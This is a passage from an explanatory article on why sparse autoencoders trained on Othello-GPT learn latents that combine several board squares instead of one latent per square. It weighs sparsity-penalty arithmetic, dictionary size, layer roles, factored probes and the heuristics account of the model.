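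The chess circuits have an easier starting point, however, because Leela receives the position of every piece as input. A latent in its first layer detects an opposing knight with perfect precision and recall. Othello-GPT first has to work out the board from the moves, so a complete graph for Othello would also have to include the many flips that determine who owns each disc.

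## Why latents and squares do not match one to one

Many latents in these circuits combine several squares, such as the latent for the pattern on A1, A2 and A3 that makes a corner move legal. In the same model, linear probes find separate directions for the contents of each square, so a dictionary with one latent per property would be possible. Researchers have proposed several reasons why SAEs learn something else. Some concern the SAE and others Othello-GPT itself, and more than one could be true.

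### Combinations cost less

Suppose the model stores "D4 is mine" along a direction $u$ and "E4 is mine" along a direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. When both are true, the activation contains $u + v$, which an SAE can rebuild in two ways:

$$u + v \;=\; 1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Two separate latents each need an activation of 1, so their total $L_1$ penalty is 2 (leaving out $\lambda$). A joint latent must also have a direction of length 1, so it needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty is 29% lower. For $k$ squares, the penalty is $k$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with a joint latent.

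The joint latent is useful only when both discs are present, so the dictionary needs other latents for the other cases. Joseph Bloom, a co-developer of the SAE library SAELens, made this argument in the discussion of Huben's study. An SAE might replace a latent for A with one for "A and B" and another for "A and B′", where B′ is an alternative to B. Bloom thought this could happen even if the model itself represents A separately.

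The table applies the idea to the whole board, on the assumption that each of the 192 properties has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and that the SAE divides the board into fixed groups of squares.

| Squares per latent | Latents needed | Active at each position | $L_1$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
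| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 |

Huben's 1,024 latents would be enough for pairs, and the 8,192 latents of later SAEs would be enough for groups of four. These latents would have perfect precision but low recall, so board reconstruction would be perfect and coverage would be low. Karvonen and colleagues measured a less extreme version of this gap.

Huben found a latent that fits this account among latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe but detected the probe's property badly. Its activations fell into two clear clusters, which did not correspond to empty, mine or theirs. On the boards that activated it most, the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. It was also partly active when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 was all white. If the directions for the five squares are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 2.24 for one latent that represents the whole line and 5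 for five separate latents. Huben identified the pattern by looking at example boards and did not measure how often the latent fires without it.

Lines like this are common in Othello because every legal move leaves a straight run of at least three discs in the mover's colour. After talking to the SAE researcher Logan Riggs, one commenter suggested that SAEs rely on these runs. If so, changing the training method would make little difference, but training on different games might change the latents a lot. Nobody seems to have tried this with Othello-GPT.

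Two earlier results don't fit the argument well. First, joint latents reduce the penalty even more with p-annealing. At $p = 0.2$, two separate latents still have a total penalty of 2, but the joint latent has a penalty of only 1.07. P-annealing should therefore favour combinations and lower coverage, yet Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage than with a constant $L_1$ penalty. Its other benefits, such as less shrinkage, may have outweighed this effect. Second, Quaisley's SAE without a sparsity penalty had a good latent for only one property. So the penalty may favour some combinations, but removing it does not produce latents for single squares.

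Evidence from artificial data is also weak. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested the hypothesis on a model with two hidden dimensions, using data built from sets of features that occur together. A commenter objected that the intended features were not the true features of the first dataset, so the SAE was right not to learn them, and the author agreed.

Bloom's version predicts that small groups of latents should together detect what a square holds. One could test this with a sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only a few latents. If the dictionary splits "D4 is mine" between two latents, a probe with two latents should work almost perfectly, but it should fail if the dictionary splits the property among fifty. Bloom wanted to see this experiment and Huben agreed that someone should run it, but no one appears to have published a result for Othello-GPT.

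The board reconstruction score of 0.95 supports the general idea, since it shows that latents can together indicate the board even when few do so alone. But the scoring rule can use any number of latents for each square, so the score does not measure how finely the dictionary divides each property. In a GPT trained on chess, probes on SAE latents did clearly worse than probes on the residual stream. This suggests that SAEs lose some information about the board, but it does not show how many latents it takes to represent each square.

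### Squares are not sparse

SAEs work best on properties that are rarely true, but the properties describing what squares contain are true a third of the time on average. Each square is always in exactly one of three states, so at any position 64 of the 192 properties are true. Critics of SAEs argue more generally that to describe many different situations with few variables, a model needs variables that can all be active at once, whereas the sparsity penalty favours variables that are mostly off.

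Bloom predicted that Huben's latents would fire too rarely to match the probe directions one to one. The average firing rates support this. A latent that never fires wrongly needs a recall of 80% to reach Huben's AUROC cutoff of 0.9, so for a property that is true a third of the time, it must fire at about 27% of positions. Huben's average latent fired at 12%, and the average latent in the dictionaries that Cao and colleagues compared fired at only 2.7% (about 219 of 8,192 were active at once). A minority of latents may fire much more often than these averages, so comparing the full distribution of firing rates with the frequencies of the 192 properties would be a useful check.

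However, Huben's SAE and those that Cao and colleagues compared all had far more than 64 active latents, so the number of active latents was not the limit. An SAE can also need fewer than 64 if it stores the empty board in its constant offset and uses latents only for discs. Before White's moves, this would take 34 latents on average.

Density can still matter because the penalty applies to each of those latents. But allowing more active latents doesn't seem to help. Karvonen and colleagues got their best board scores at moderate sparsity, not at the highest $L_0$. One possible reason, suggested by experiments on language models, is that SAEs can mix features when $L_0$ is too high as well as when it is too low.

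### Small or undertrained dictionaries

Huben's SAE had more than five times as many latents as there are board properties, but it also had to represent everything else in the activations. Giving each of the 960 possible flipping patterns its own latent would use nearly all of a 1,024-latent dictionary.

A dictionary that is too small can also blur the latents it does learn. Suppose the SAE has a latent for "D4 is mine", with direction $u$, but none for "E4 is mine", with direction $v$. If E4 is mine in a share $r$ of the positions where D4 is mine, the direction that gives the lowest average squared error for the first latent is proportional to

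$$u + r\,v .$$

With $r = 0.6$, the latent's cosine similarity with $u$ is only 0.86. The latent has absorbed part of its neighbour because the two usually occur together. Runs of one colour create such correlations between neighbouring squares. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that this kind of merging affects narrow SAEs more than wide ones, and suggests that it may be a core reason why SAEs do worse than supervised methods.

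Larger dictionaries should have better latents for single squares if size is the main problem, but worse ones if the main problem is the saving from combinations, because they have more room for combinations. Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage with 8,192 latents than with 4,096, which favours size as the explanation, at least in that range.

Larger dictionaries and longer training do not seem to be enough, though. The larger, longer-trained dictionaries that Cao and colleagues compared still scored well below the maximum on coverage, so they were far from having one perfect latent per property. More capacity probably explains part of the improvement since Huben's study, but nobody has shown that more latents or more data would close the remaining gap.

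### What the late layers need

Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, and once it has computed them, it no longer needs to represent who owns each disc. Latents for single squares should therefore be most common in the middle layers. Huben's counts by layer fit this, as does the informal report on the original model, where latents in the later layers more often represented combinations of a few neighbouring squares.

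That commenter also suspected that the contents of squares take up a smaller part of the activation in late layers. This would affect SAEs much more than probes. A probe can multiply a weak signal by a large weight, so its accuracy depends on the signal's size relative to the noise, not on its absolute size. An SAE is trained to reconstruct a signal only if this reduces the error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. With a squared-error loss and a penalty coefficient of $\lambda$, it drops any direction whose strength is below $\lambda/2$. A probe could therefore read a square almost perfectly from an activation even when the SAE leaves that square out of its reconstruction.

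One could test this by measuring, at each layer, how much of the activation's variance lies along the probe directions and comparing it with the number of single-square latents. The existing evidence is indirect. Probe accuracy stays above 99% in the last three layers, but edits to the board stop working in the last two, and Zhang found fewer latents with simple rules in deeper layers. But Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt most of the board at layer 5, so their SAEs can't have missed most of the squares there. The role of late layers explains Huben's low first count better than it explains the gap between coverage and reconstruction.

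### A factored board

The tensor product probe of Lee and colleagues , with its vectors $r_s$ for squares and $f_c$ for contents, raises another possibility, that the directions for single squares are projections of a more structured representation. In a tensor product representation, the board is a single matrix,

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top},$$

where $y(s)$ is what square $s$ holds. To flip the disc on D4 from theirs to mine, one subtracts $r_{D4} f_{\text{theirs}}^{\top}$ and adds $r_{D4} f_{\text{mine}}^{\top}$. Lee and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board this way, translating each change back into the residual stream.

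An SAE's dictionary is only a list of directions, with nothing to indicate that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" concern the same square, or that "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" concern the same owner. Lee and colleagues ask whether some SAE latents might represent interactions between components such as square and owner, which would make those latents hard to interpret as separate features.

A flat dictionary can still express a factored board. Each product $r_s f_c^{\top}$ is a fixed matrix, and the link between the matrix and the activation is linear, so each of the 192 pairings corresponds to one fixed direction. Lee and colleagues calculated these directions from their probe and compared them with ordinary linear probes. With 64 numbers per square, the directions matched the linear probes almost perfectly, because a probe of that size can represent the linear probes in another form. With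 56 numbers, the match was still close. A factored board therefore does not explain why an SAE would fail to learn one latent per property.

It is also uncertain how much of the factored structure comes from the model. In one control, Lee and colleagues assigned a random vector to each combination of square and content, then created an artificial activation for each board by summing its 64 vectors. These activations have no shared structure between squares, yet a tensor product probe trained on them also reached 99% accuracy. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that Othello-GPT itself uses a factored form.

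The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a control with randomly filled boards. So some of the structure comes from the kinds of boards that occur in real games, but Othello-GPT's activations contain more than those boards explain.

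Cao and colleagues got a similar result with their own training recipe. At layer 5, their tensor product probe was 99.20% accurate and their linear probe was 99.37% accurate. They also found that the angle between content vectors varied from 104.5° to 131.3° across random seeds without affecting accuracy. A change elsewhere in the probe's weights can offset a change in these vectors, so there is no unique set of components for an SAE to find.

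The geometry could still influence which squares an SAE combines. If the directions for two properties have a cosine similarity of $c$, the penalty is $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$ for a joint latent, instead of 2 for separate latents. This is a 29% reduction at $c = 0$, 13% at $c = 0.5$, and 50% at $c = -0.5$. If the penalty causes the combinations, latents should more often join properties whose directions point away from each other. The released SAEs would be enough to test this.

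### Many local rules

Othello-GPT itself may also work with combinations of squares. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 study by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined the model's MLP neurons rather than SAE latents. It concluded that the model probably computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure.

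One example is the layer 1 neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" after a move on A4. The same rule does not work when shifted to other parts of the board. When the neuron fires wrongly, the model takes more layers to reach the right answer. When Lin's group applied a probe after every layer, the represented contents of squares fluctuated in layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many imperfect rules were adding and removing evidence.

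The evidence is stronger for legal moves. Lin's group counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each with an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the mover's own discs at the end. The count includes patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. They found 610 neurons that detect one or more patterns for a single move with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. The share was 90.6% when the group lowered the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and included neurons that detect patterns for several moves.

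Switching off one pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of moves to other squares by 0.03%. Switching one off in layer 7 raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the layer 7 neurons suppress legal moves, like the inhibitory latents in OthelloGPT-small.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended the search with decision trees that apply at most four tests to the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, such a tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. Legal-move accuracy stayed high when the trees' predictions replaced the activations of the well-fitted neurons, but fell sharply when average activations were used instead.

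The rules don't account for everything the model does. In one test on the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, switching off the neurons for a pattern cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% in controls. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* takes the other cases, where the move kept more of its probability, as a sign of other mechanisms. It also notes separate evidence for circuits that carry flips from move to move without such rules.

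If the model works this way, dictionaries should contain latents for patterns and flips, and single squares should appear mainly as parts of these. The circuits of He and colleagues and the corner pattern in OthelloGPT-small fit this prediction. But the argument is stronger for dictionaries trained on MLP outputs than for those trained on the residual stream. Hundreds of rules may add evidence along the same direction for "B4 is theirs", and an SAE trained on the residual stream receives only the sum, in which that direction could be a valid feature.

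There is some evidence that each square has one shared location in the residual stream. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a probe at layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the two directions that distinguish a square's contents and trained a new probe, which reached only 33%. They concluded that the model has no second copy of the board. The 33% is oddly low, since always guessing "empty" for a corner should do better in ordinary games, but it may depend on how they sampled the positions. Still, the new probe should have found a second copy if one existed.

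Commenters on the heuristics study questioned whether a collection of rules is different from an algorithm. A program that checks legal moves in a loop also performs many local checks, and if they all ran in parallel, they would look like many unrelated rules. If a short description could generate all the rules, the model would have learned an algorithm. This distinction matters little for SAEs, because the model's units would be local checks in either case.

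Whether the combinations come from the model or from the SAE matters more. The random code of Lee and colleagues could be used to test this, because it represents every square separately by construction but uses boards from real games. If an SAE trained on these artificial activations learned latents for lines of discs, the cause would have to be the sparsity penalty and the correlations between squares. If its latents resembled those from Othello-GPT, there would be little reason to attribute the combinations to the model's rules.

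### The dispute over what follows

Bloom and Huben agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what they mean for SAEs. "You don't get to pick the ontology," Bloom wrote, meaning that researchers can't decide in advance which concepts a model uses. A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model treats it as a basic unit. Bloom saw no clear reason to expect latents that classify the board as probes do, except for legal moves. Bloom argued that without a good account of how Othello-GPT works, a missing latent for the square D4 shows only that the SAE did not find what the researcher expected.

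Huben accepted that researchers can't choose the ontology but thought this was what made the result interesting. Othello-GPT might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that is alien to them. Huben meant the example to show that an SAE could find many interpretable latents and still miss the concepts people understand. He worried that the same could happen with a far more capable AI system, where the missing concepts might matter. After Bloom's criticism, Huben also softened the study's main claim and called it a demonstration from a single case.

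Editing the model's internal board state changes its predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. This supports Huben on one point, that the contents of squares are not just a human description that happens to correlate with the activations. Bloom's objection still applies to the form of the representation, because a model can use this information without a separate unit for each square.

The later reconstruction results make Huben's concern less serious for Othello but don't remove it. Karvonen and colleagues could combine latents into a board because they already knew the true board and could label each latent with the squares it indicates. They acknowledge that their measures depend on which properties researchers think of in advance. Someone who didn't know Othello and looked at latents one at a time might find lines of white discs and patterns around empty squares. They would then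 have to work out what the latents have in common to infer a board with 64 separate squares, and no study has tested whether anyone could do that without already knowing about the board.
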